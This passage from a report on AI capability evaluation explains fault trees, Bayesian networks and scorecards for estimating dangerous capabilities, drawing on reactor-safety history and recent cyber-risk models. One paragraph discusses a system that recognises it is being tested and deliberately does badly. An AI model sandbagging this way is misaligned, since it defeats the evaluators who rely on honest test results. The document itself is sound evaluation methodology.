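| 2-of-3 | it has at least two | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.65 |
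| Noisy AND | it has all three and also manages to combine them, which it does 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.6³ = 0.17 |
| Noisy OR | at least one ability works, when each ability that it has works half the time | 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66 |

The 2-of-3 gate is a k-of-n gate, which needs at least k of its n inputs. It suits a task where, for instance, any two of three stolen passwords will open a safe.

With a noisy gate, the output can be uncertain even when the inputs are known. A noisy AND gate can account for planning and recovery from mistakes, which tests of single stages mostly leave out. Its extra factor (0.8 in the table) is the share of cases in which a system that can do every part also completes the whole task.

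A leak term covers routes that nobody listed. If λ is the probability that the system succeeds by an unlisted route when all the listed routes fail, then:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − P(success by a listed route))

If the listed routes give a probability of 0.41 and the leak λ is 0.05, the total is 0.44. If the listed routes give zero, the total is 0.05, so the estimate can't fall below λ however badly the system does on the tests.

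In the five-stage example, suppose that the evaluators discover another way past stage C. They test it on 20 targets and it works on 10, a success rate of 0.50. Call the original route C1 and the new one C2. If the two are independent, the system gets past stage C with probability 1 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80, up from 0.60. The estimate for the whole task rises from 0.31 to 0.41:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.41

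### Sufficient sets and blocking sets

A sufficient set is a smallest group of abilities that together are enough for the full capability. It corresponds to a minimal cut set in an ordinary fault tree. The evaluator finds the sufficient sets by writing the tree as a logical formula and multiplying out the brackets:

A and B and (C1 or C2) and D and E
= (A and B and C1 and D and E) or (A and B and C2 and D and E)

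Each bracket in the last line is a sufficient set. In a more complicated tree, one bracket may contain everything in another plus something extra, and she then deletes the longer one.

A blocking set is a smallest group of abilities whose absence rules out the full capability. To find these, she writes out what it takes for the formula to be false:

not A, or not B, or (not C1 and not C2), or not D, or not E

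This gives five blocking sets. A system cannot do the task if it lacks any one of A, B, D or E, or if it lacks both routes at stage C.

The number of sufficient sets can grow very quickly. A task with ten stages and two routes past each has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sufficient sets, but only ten blocking sets. Showing that a system lacks both abilities in one blocking set would rule out the full capability without testing the other nine stages, provided there is no third route past that stage. But failures are weaker evidence than successes, so a system that fails by both known routes may still have one of the abilities.

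### Choosing the next test

Evaluators with a limited budget can use the tree to decide which component to test again. The Birnbaum importance of a component, which takes its name from the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the difference it makes to the top event:

importance of D = P(success if D always works) − P(success if D never works)

D's importance is 0.55 − 0, or 0.55. C1's is 0.51 − 0.26, or about 0.26, because C2 still works half the time when C1 fails. An important component may not be worth testing again if the evaluators already know its success rate well. Multiplying a component's importance by the typical sampling error of its measured rate gives the uncertainty it adds to the estimate for the whole task.

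| Component | Success rate | Importance | Sampling error (20 targets) | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.046 |
| C1 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.028 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.023 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.021 |

The evaluators should test stage D next, although the system does worse at stage C by either route. C2 would be the best component to test if an expert had suggested it, nobody had tried it, and the evaluators treated every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average would still be 0.50, but the typical error would be 0.29, so C2 would add 0.059.

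The six sampling errors combine to about 0.09. The estimate of 0.41 exceeds the 10% minimum by more than three times that amount, so more tests of the same kind are very unlikely to change the conclusion. The evaluators would do better to spend the money checking whether the stages are independent and whether the tree is missing anything.

### Shared causes

Both of the tank's pumps depend on one power supply, so the fault tree lists the power supply separately. An engineer who left it out would estimate a 1% chance of losing the water, when the true chance is 2%. An AI system's results at different stages also have shared causes, such as careless owners and the system's own blind spots.

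When success on one part makes success on another more likely, assuming independence understates the danger in an AND chain and overstates it in an OR gate. In an OR gate, the alternative routes tend to fail on the same targets, so a second route adds little to the chance of success.

Both errors can occur in the same tree. Suppose half the targets have weak defences and half have strong ones, and the stages are independent within each half. Each component's average success rate is the same as before.

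| | Weak defences | Strong defences | All targets | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stage C by either route | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Whole task | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The success rate at stage C falls from 0.80 to 0.71, but the rate for the whole task rises from 0.41 to 0.50, because the AND chain affects the result more than the single OR gate in this tree. A tree made up mostly of alternatives would behave differently. If ten independent routes each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 89%, but if all ten work on exactly the same targets, the chance is 20%.

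Once evaluators know about a shared cause, they can calculate the tree separately for each group of targets and average the results, as in the table. Bayesian networks handle more complicated cases. Estimating the strength of a shared cause from few data is harder, and the best-known fault trees got it badly wrong.

Those trees are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated how often American nuclear reactors would have serious accidents. One calculation estimated how often three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into a reactor to shut it down, would all fail. Each rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that affects every rod, all three fail about once in a million times. The study's team took the geometric mean of the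 two figures (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion.

The Commission later asked an outside group to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower figure absurd and saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same figures would have been about 500 times higher. Where data are this scarce, they preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number, provided the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

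### Whether the tree is complete

A fault tree can only include the routes that somebody thought of. The reactor team had good reasons to think it had found the important ones. About 60 people worked on the study over three years, and they could draw on more than 20 years of earlier accident analysis. They knew where all the significant radioactive material in a plant was, and that a large release required the fuel to melt, so every serious accident had to involve that one well-understood event. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission admitted in its summary of the study that there was "no way of proving" that the team had considered every accident sequence that mattered.

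The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Lewis and colleagues found this range much too narrow. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the way the study handled failures with a shared cause. They added that it is "conceptually impossible" for a tree to be complete in the mathematical sense, so an analyst can only try to show that the omissions add little risk. Some members of the group thought that unlisted accident sequences would at most multiply the risk by a small factor, but another, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could establish this for a system as complex as a reactor.

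Despite their criticisms, Lewis and colleagues called the fault-tree method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, because the study gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which was more favourable, concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small. Both reviews found that the study had claimed too much precision, though they disagreed about the direction of its error. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission's eventual response that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk.

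In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. At a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in 500 reactor-years, roughly the industry's experience at the time, is 2.5%. At five times that rate, it is about 12%. A single accident is weak evidence about a rate, though it fits the criticism that the range was too narrow. The tree's list of routes held up better than its numbers. The accident started with a small loss of cooling water, which the operators made worse by mistake, and the study had already identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk.

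An evaluator of AI systems is in a weaker position than the reactor team. She usually has no single event, like the melting of the fuel, that every route must pass through, and there are many more ways to break into a computer network than to melt a reactor's fuel. The AI system can also generate paths that are not in the diagram, which is why Wisakanto and colleagues warn that fault trees can be inadequate for AI. AISI's engineers saw this happen when a model found an unexpected five-step route through their own research platform.

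A related worry is that abilities that look harmless individually may be dangerous together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this formally, representing capabilities as points and adding rules under which a group of capabilities together produces a new one. Suppose the only rule is that two harmless capabilities together produce a forbidden one. An AI agent with just one of the pair can never reach the forbidden capability, but two agents, one with each capability, can reach it by working together. Certifying each system as safe is therefore not enough to certify a combination of them.

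The proof is correct but very simple, since the rule is just an AND gate. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical phenomenon is not new and presents its application to AI agents as the contribution. Some of his evidence is more informative. Of 900 recorded runs of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier capabilities at once. These were everyday tasks, but they suggest that such combinations are common.

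The theorem is a much stronger objection to approving components one by one than to using fault trees, which exist to represent combinations. If the evaluators draw the AND gate, the tree will show that the pair is dangerous. The theorem also gives them a reason to include every ability an attacker could combine, even those of other models and of the people using them, but it cannot show which combinations are actually dangerous.

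Spera also appears to be mistaken in claiming that it is computationally hard to check whether a given group is a smallest dangerous one. His own fast algorithm works out everything a group of capabilities can produce, so an evaluator can run it on the whole group and then again with each member removed in turn. Listing all the dangerous groups is the hard part, because there may be an enormous number of them.

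### What an incomplete tree can support

Defenders of the method can reply that a tree, like a list of milestones, can be incomplete and still show that a capability exists, because one working route is enough and omitted routes only make the estimate too low. A tree must include every route to show that the capability is absent.

Højmark and colleagues' ten harmless tasks suggest how large the leak can be. Their strict grading counted only the listed route, so the share of failed runs that still reached the right answer is a rough measure of λ. It was zero for the doubling task, about 14% for a typical task, and around 80% for the freon and food sales tasks. The true leaks may be smaller, since some of these runs may have failed only because they didn't submit intermediate results. But a leak of 14% would put a system above a 10% minimum even if it failed on every listed route. To show that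 a system lacks the capability, an evaluator would need evidence that her own tree leaks much less than this, which seems hard to get for a task that nobody can safely run from start to finish.

The reply works only when the problem is missing routes. If the tree omits something that every route requires, such as avoiding detection, evaluators could conclude that the system has a capability it lacks.

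This risk is easier to control than the risk of missing a route, because the evaluators have to check only one route for gaps, and they can ask a skilled person to follow it from start to finish on a harmless substitute. They can also calculate how large an error would overturn the finding. In the five-stage example, the estimate of 0.41 is about four times the 10% minimum. If omitted requirements are the only source of error, they would have to stop the system in about three-quarters of the runs that would otherwise succeed to bring its true success rate below that minimum.

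## Bayesian networks

A fault tree shows how component abilities combine into the full capability. But evaluators have to infer those abilities from test results, and a system can pass a test by luck or fail one because the evaluators prompted it badly. A Bayesian network also includes the tests, so evaluators can use the results to estimate how likely the system is to have each ability.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the method of Bayesian networks in 1988. Each uncertain quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

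### Building a small network

Suppose an evaluator assumes that a system can do stages A, B and E of the five-stage task, but is unsure about C and D. To keep the tables short, she treats each ability as present or absent and each test result as a pass or a fail.

She starts with a hidden node, F, for the full capability. Two more hidden nodes, for the abilities at C and D, point to F. This part of the network is a noisy AND gate written as a table. Each ability node also points to the result of its own test, T. She then adds a node, Q, for whether elicitation was adequate. Q points to both test results because the same team ran both tests with the same tools and budget.

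| Node | Depends on | Probability of "yes" (invented) | Where the number could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at C, ability at D | Nothing | 0.50 each | Results from similar earlier systems |
| Full capability (F) | Both abilities | 0.80 with both, otherwise 0 | Harmless tasks where evaluators measured the parts and the whole |
| Adequate elicitation (Q) | Nothing | 0.70 | How often a second, better-funded team gets a pass where the first got a failure |
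| Passing each test (T) | The ability, and elicitation | 0.90 with the ability and adequate elicitation, 0.20 with the ability and poor elicitation, 0.10 without the ability | Trials on systems whose abilities evaluators already know |

Before any test, her credence in the full capability is 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 0.20. The probability of any complete set of answers is the product of one entry from each table:

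P(all six answers) = P(C) × P(D) × P(F | C, D) × P(Q) × P(T for C | C, Q) × P(T for D | D, Q)

Six yes-or-no quantities have 64 possible combinations, so she would have to supply 63 numbers without the arrows, but at most 15 with them. The arrows reduce the count less if many nodes point to the same one, since a full table for a capability that depends on ten abilities has 1,024 rows. A noisy AND gate avoids this because it requires only the probability that a system with all ten abilities has the capability.

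Where measurements are scarce, experts can fill in the tables. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, suggest treating an expert's estimate as an imaginary set of data, with a larger set for a more confident expert. For example, an estimate of 0.80 for the probability that a system with both abilities can do the whole task might count as 8 successes among 10 imaginary systems. If evaluators then study five real systems with both abilities, and only two can do the whole task, the estimate falls to 10/15, or 0.67.

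### Reasoning back from the results

Suppose the system passes both tests. With adequate elicitation, the probability that it has a given ability and passes the test is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, and the probability that it lacks the ability but passes anyway is 0.05. With poor elicitation, the two figures are 0.10 and 0.05. Therefore:

P(passes both tests) = 0.7 × 0.50² + 0.3 × 0.15² = 0.182

P(passes both tests and has both abilities) = 0.7 × 0.45² + 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.145

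Dividing the second figure by the first gives a credence of 0.80 that the system has both abilities. Multiplying by the 0.80 chance that it can combine them gives 0.64 for the full capability. The same calculation works for the other possible results.

| Result | Credence in the full capability | Credence that elicitation was adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Passes both | 0.64 | 0.96 |
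| Passes one, fails the other | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Fails both | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The probability that a system has the full capability is almost the same whether it passes one test or neither. A single pass is good evidence for one of the abilities, but it also suggests that elicitation was adequate, which makes the failure on the other test stronger evidence that the system lacks the other ability. An assessor who scored the two tests separately would miss this effect.

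The credence cannot rise above 0.80, however well the system does on these tests, because neither test checks whether the system can combine the stages. Only a test of planning, or of the whole task on a harmless substitute, could raise that limit.

### Tests that repeat the same evidence

The most common way to get too high a credence is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose an assessor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a system has a capability, and the system passes three tests. A system with the capability passes each test 90% of the time and a system without it 30% of the time, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the tests are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that the results have no connection except through whether the system has the capability, the ratios multiply:

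1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, a credence of 0.87

If the second and third tests only repeat the first, so that any system that passes one passes all three, the assessor may count the ratio only once:

1/4 × 3 = 0.75, a credence of 0.43

Real tests are usually somewhere between these extremes. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the answers to all three tests leaked into the system's training data, and that a system passes all three if it has seen the answers. If there was no leak, a capable system passes each test 87.5% of the time and an incapable one 12.5% of the time. The overall pass rates for a single test are still 90% and 30%. But the probability of passing all three is 0.74 for a capable system and 0.20 for an incapable one, so the three passes together have a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 instead of 27, and the credence is only 0.48.

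One test with fresh questions that cannot have leaked would help more than any number of additional tests like the three old ones. A pass on it has a likelihood ratio of 0.875/0.125, or 7, and would raise the credence to 0.86. In the network, the possible leak is a node with arrows to the three old tests but not to the new one.

Evidence can overlap in less obvious ways. An expert may base her opinion on a test score the network already includes, or two tests of different skills may both depend on the same general ability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that AI capabilities tend to improve together. A system good at creating malware is also likely to be good at evading detection. The paper says that most current risk models nevertheless assume independence, and that this is "rarely justified".

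Without the independence assumption, a model of five quantities has ten pairs that might be dependent, and a model of ten has 45. According to the workshop paper, estimates of these dependences may be too uncertain to be worth adding. Adding a single node for a suspected shared cause, such as a leak, takes less work than estimating 45 separate correlations, but this approach covers only the causes that somebody has thought of.

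### Failures caused by weak elicitation

The small network already contained a shared cause of failure, poor elicitation. Its effect is easiest to see with a single test. Suppose a capable system passes 90% of well-elicited tests and 20% of poorly elicited ones, and an incapable system passes 10% of either. If elicitation was certainly good, an incapable system is nine times as likely to fail as a capable one (0.90/0.10). With a 30% chance of poor elicitation:

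P(fail | capable) = 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31

P(fail | incapable) = 0.90

0.90/0.31 ≈ 2.9

An assessor who started at 0.50 would drop to 0.10 after a well-elicited failure, but only to 0.26 if she had this doubt about elicitation. The doubt weakens the evidence from a pass much less, lowering its likelihood ratio from 9 to 6.9, because poor elicitation makes a capable system fail more often but does not make an incapable one pass.

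Repeating the test with the same setup does not solve the problem. Three failures reduce the odds by a factor of 4.7, rather than the 2.9³ (about 24) that independent failures would give, because one bad setup can explain all three. If the evaluators instead use the effort to improve elicitation, and lower the chance that it is poor to 5%, a single failure reduces the odds by a factor of 6.7.

A system may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, a possibility that worried participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop. The evaluator can represent this with the same node by changing the table. If the system never passes while holding back, the 20% chance of passing becomes zero and the factor for one failure falls from 2.9 to 2.4. Better prompting might not reduce the 30% chance that the system is holding back, so she would need other evidence that it was trying.

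### Estimating abilities from many test items

Treating an ability as present or absent throws away information about how hard the tests were. Many statistical models instead give each ability a value on a scale and compare it with the difficulty of each test item:

P(success on an item) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system whose ability matches an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is two units higher, it succeeds 88% of the time, and if it is two units lower, 12%. Analysts can estimate the ability that best explains a system's pattern of successes, along with a range of uncertainty.

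HiBayES, a framework that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues developed at AISI in 2025, applies a broad family of such models to AI evaluations. It is designed for layered results, such as repeated attempts at the same task and several tasks in the same domain. Suppose a system makes 20 attempts at each of five tasks, and always succeeds at three and always fails at two. An analyst who treats the 100 attempts as independent would estimate a 60% success rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points. But for predicting success on a new task, there are only five observations, so the typical error is about 22 points. A layered model makes this correction, which is another way to avoid counting evidence twice.

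*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced measurement layouts, which represent several abilities at once. The analyst describes each task by its demands and specifies how these demands and the system's abilities produce success or failure. For a hacking task, the demands might be the number of steps and the difficulty of the software flaw. If a system exploits difficult flaws in short tasks but fails long tasks with easy flaws, the layout would indicate that its planning is weak. If all the long tasks also had difficult flaws, the analyst could not tell from the results whether the system was poor at planning or at hacking.

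Both approaches could replace the invented pass rates in the small network with estimates, based on data, of how test results depend on abilities. Neither can fill in the table that connects the abilities to the full capability unless the analyst also has results for the whole task or something very similar.

### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

The most detailed application to AI so far appears to be a set of models that SaferAI, a non-profit organisation working on AI risk management, published in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built networks for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each network estimates the damage that attackers would cause in a year:

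expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into steps. It used the "tactics" in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. There are 14 tactics, including gaining initial access and moving between machines. The team left out any that a scenario did not need, and it left out evading defences from some scenarios where the success rates of other steps already took account of it. It decided against using attack trees because a tree describes one particular computer network, data at that level are scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers.

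An attack succeeds only if every included tactic succeeds. Within a tactic, an AND, OR, or CHOICE gate combines the different methods. A CHOICE gate means the attacker can try only one method. The model has no leak term for methods outside the list.

The arrows start at the AI system's scores on two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Arrows run from each score to the steps the team thought it was most informative about. Each step has a table that gives the attacker's chance of success if the AI can solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty, assuming that he has passed the previous step. Multiplying these chances follows the chain rule only if passing one step means having passed all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can repeat tactics and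 use them in various orders. The multiplication may therefore miss some dependence between steps.

Experts supplied a most likely value and a range for each quantity. The team turned these into Beta distributions for probabilities, which always stay between 0 and 1, and PERT distributions for quantities such as the number of attackers. The mean of a PERT distribution is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

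If the most likely number of attackers is 20 and the range is 10 to 90, the mean is 30, because the range extends much further above 20 than below it.

The team then used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from every distribution, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. In each round, it took all the values from a single expert. Suppose one expert gives an attacker a 90% chance of success at each of two steps, and another gives 10%. Taking one expert at a time gives overall success rates of 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25, and would ignore that an expert who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the next.

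The table compares attackers who use the best AI systems of October 2025 with attackers who use no AI. The levels run from amateurs (1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (5).

| Scenario | Attacker's level | Expected damage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Higher | Higher |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | 2 | Higher | No improvement |
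| Stealing and selling access to networks | 2 | Higher | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower | No improvement |

AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing. The two decreases are not very convincing. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and AI models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight. The simulated responses suggested that current AI might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which reduced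 the mean even when the most likely value hardly changed.

For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. This suggests the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and think the models are more useful for comparing options, such as which defences to strengthen first.

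The networks estimate risk, which can differ from capability, so better numbers would still not show whether a system has a full capability. In the scenario of ransomware against large firms, AI raised the attacker's chance of success but lowered the expected damage, partly because the simulated experts expected lower ransom payments. The chance of success is closer to a measure of capability, but it depends on the attacker's existing skill as well as on the AI.

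The networks also calculate only forwards, from a test score to its consequences, whereas the small network can work backwards. Murray and colleagues say the tables do not contain enough information for other inferences, such as estimating the chance of success at one tactic given success at another.

### The probability of crossing a threshold

A trigger requires a probability that a system has crossed a stated threshold. The January 2026 proposal by Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closer to providing one. They criticise AI companies for treating thresholds as strict cut-offs, so that a system just below the threshold counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous. The last node of their network represents the threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and the network gives a probability for each.

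Their main example is phishing with AI. The nodes include how convincing the messages are, how well the attacker can choose targets, how much of the work is automated, and how good the defences are. They list evidence that could inform each node, such as capability tests, reports from security companies and studies of how employees behave. In one experiment they cite, for example, 54% of recipients clicked when the messages came from a fully automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing.

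The threshold in this example is also a risk threshold. It depends on whether attackers are outpacing defenders, so a system could cross it because companies cut their security budgets. To estimate the probability of a capability, an evaluator could use the same method but make the full capability the final node and hold the targets and their defences fixed. This would remove the nodes about attackers' behaviour, which are among the hardest to assign probabilities to.

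The two teams' approaches also suit different questions. SaferAI's networks follow particular attacks step by step, which helps show where AI makes the most difference. The Berkeley design puts the factors that determine a threshold, including defences, into one network, but gives less detail about any particular attack.

### Objections to the numbers and the structure

Critics can reasonably object that a Bayesian network turns guesses into a precise-looking probability. Murray and colleagues answer that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult with words like "significant". An evaluator can also change each doubtful number and check whether the conclusion still holds. Here are four such changes to the small network.

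| Change | Credence before the tests | After two passes | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Each ability has a prior of 0.30 instead of 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| A system with both abilities can combine them 50% of the time instead of 80% | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| A system without an ability passes the test 30% of the time instead of 10% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
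| The chance of poor elicitation is 5% instead of 30% | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The chance of poor elicitation hardly affects the credence after two passes, but it changes the credence after two failures by a factor of more than three. Someone trying to show that the system has the capability should therefore focus on checking how often incapable systems pass and whether capable ones can combine the stages. Someone trying to show that it lacks the capability should first improve elicitation. This guidance is an advantage over an unexplained expert judgment, but the credence after two passes still ranges from 0.40 to 0.65 in the table, even when only one number changes at a time.

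Priors are a harder problem, because people can disagree about them without disagreeing about any test. Assessors who start at 0.05 and 0.50 would reach 0.59 and 0.96 after three independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Three more such passes would bring both above 0.97. If the tests overlap, the disagreement can last indefinitely. Evaluators can avoid part of the dispute by reporting a likelihood ratio for the combined evidence, which readers can apply to their own priors. But this only works for evidence about the top node as a whole, since the ratio depends on the tables in between, including the priors for the abilities.

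Nobody has shown that the structure of any of these risk networks is right. Modellers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but the catastrophes that concern them here have not happened. Jackson and colleagues, who include members of both the SaferAI and Berkeley teams, acknowledge in a workshop paper that there is no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show defenders reacting to attackers who then change their methods.

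The modellers offer some partial checks. The workshop paper suggests comparing individual probability tables with randomised trials, for example on how much AI helps novice hackers. The Berkeley proposal suggests testing whether a network given only data from before a known attack would have predicted it. The SaferAI methodology by Murray and colleagues points out that a numerical forecast can at least fail visibly. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay the same, someone has to explain the discrepancy.

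A Bayesian network that estimates a capability is easier to check than one that estimates risk, because evaluators can use it to predict success on harmless tasks and see whether predictions with a credence of 0.80 come true about 80% of the time. This test would not prove that the network works for dangerous tasks, but it would expose a structure that fails even on harmless ones.

SaferAI's reliance on two benchmarks is a more specific weakness. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although phishing is one of the nine scenarios. The networks also represent a system by the hardest task it can solve. This assumes that it can solve all the easier ones, which is not always true of AI systems. Once a system solves every task, its score cannot rise, so the networks would give the same estimate for any stronger successor.

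Murray and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems and would like to use more benchmarks, but simply adding them would require far more estimates. If each benchmark has five difficulty levels, one benchmark needs five estimates for every factor, two need 25 and three need 125. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues suggest adding hidden nodes for underlying abilities. Their networks would then be more like the small one, with abilities between the tests and the outcome.

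The workshop paper recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Agreement would increase confidence, and disagreement would show which assumptions matter most. This seems a sensible way to find mistakes in a network's structure. However, if all the models use the same benchmark scores and the same experts, errors in those inputs could affect every model, so an assessor should count their agreement as little more than one result.

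## Expert-weighted scoring

In a scorecard, experts give each component test a weight, and the weighted results add up to a single score. This requires far fewer numbers than a Bayesian network, which needs one for every entry in its tables. "Expert-weighted scoring" can also mean that several experts estimate a probability and an analyst gives more weight to those with better records. A scorecard can mislead because of the formula that combines the tests, while an expert panel can mislead because its members are overconfident or share the same mistakes.

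### Giving weights to tests

Most scorecards use a weighted average. Suppose a task has five necessary components with equal weights, and a system scores 0.90 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Its average is 0.72, although it cannot complete the task. Its geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five scores) and its lowest score are both 0. The table compares this system with three others, the last of which is the earlier five-stage example.

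| Scores on the five components | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Chance of completing the task, if the components are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on four, 0 on the fifth | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 on four, 0.02 on the fifth | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.72 on all five | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

Three of the systems have the same average, but their chances of completing the task range from zero to 19%. Putting more weight on the fifth component does not fix this. If that component counts for 40% of the score and the others for 15% each, the first system still scores 0.54.

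The weights in an average determine how much a gain on one component offsets a loss on another. If one component has twice the weight of another, a system can offset a one-point loss on the first with a two-point gain on the second. An expert who gives a component a high weight may only mean that the task is impossible without it, and no weight in an average can represent that. Some bodies instead count how many criteria a case meets, as the World Health Organization does for disease outbreaks, but this lets any criterion substitute for any other.

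The geometric mean is very sensitive near zero. A single success in 50 attempts at the fifth component raises it from 0 to 0.42, while the chance of completing the whole task rises only to about 1%. Using the lowest component score as the overall score is steadier but ignores the other four components. A system that scores 0.60 on all five components gets the same result as one that scores 0.60 on one and 1 on the rest, although the first would complete about 8% of its attempts and the second 60%. When the task requires every component, evaluators would do better to multiply the success rates and then correct for dependence.

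Averaging makes sense when the tests are repeated measurements of the same ability, like the questions in an exam. An example protocol from ARC Evals (now METR) uses averaging to measure how well AI agents work on their own. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to about a month. It then averages the success rates within each level, adds up the seven averages to get a number L, and converts L into a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. The group rejected using the agent's best result because it is noisier and one memorised task could distort it.

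Even here, an average can be a poor summary of an agent's abilities. One of the protocol's hypothetical agents does nearly all the short tasks, half of those that take a few hours and almost nothing longer, so its horizon is 1.7 hours. Another fails 30% of the tasks that take several minutes but completes 20% of the month-long ones, and its horizon is 2.8 hours. ARC Evals advises treating the second score as misleading, since an agent with such an uneven profile probably has abilities the scale does not capture. It also acknowledges that it has not tested the scoring scheme empirically.

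Strength in one component can also make up for weakness in another when there is a substitute. A system that excels at exploiting software flaws may not need to deceive anyone, and a criminal who writes good phishing messages can supply that skill himself. A fault tree has an OR gate for each such substitute, whereas averaging lets a high score on any component offset a low score on any other.

### Turning a score into a probability

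To convert a score into a probability that the system has the full capability, an analyst calibrates it against earlier cases in which evaluators measured both the score and performance on the whole task. If 50 earlier systems scored between 0.70 and 0.75, and 10 of them had the full capability, a new system with a score of 0.72 would get a credence of about 0.20, not 0.72. Calibration works only while new systems resemble the old ones. If developers start training their models on the component tests, scores will rise faster than the ability to do the whole task, and the old calibration will give credences that are too high.

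For dangerous tasks there are hardly any such cases, so experts usually supply the conversion. In GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti uses historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events to convert a hypothetical evaluation result into a risk estimate. In his example, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of the operational side of an attack also finds a significant effect. He estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. He puts the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic.

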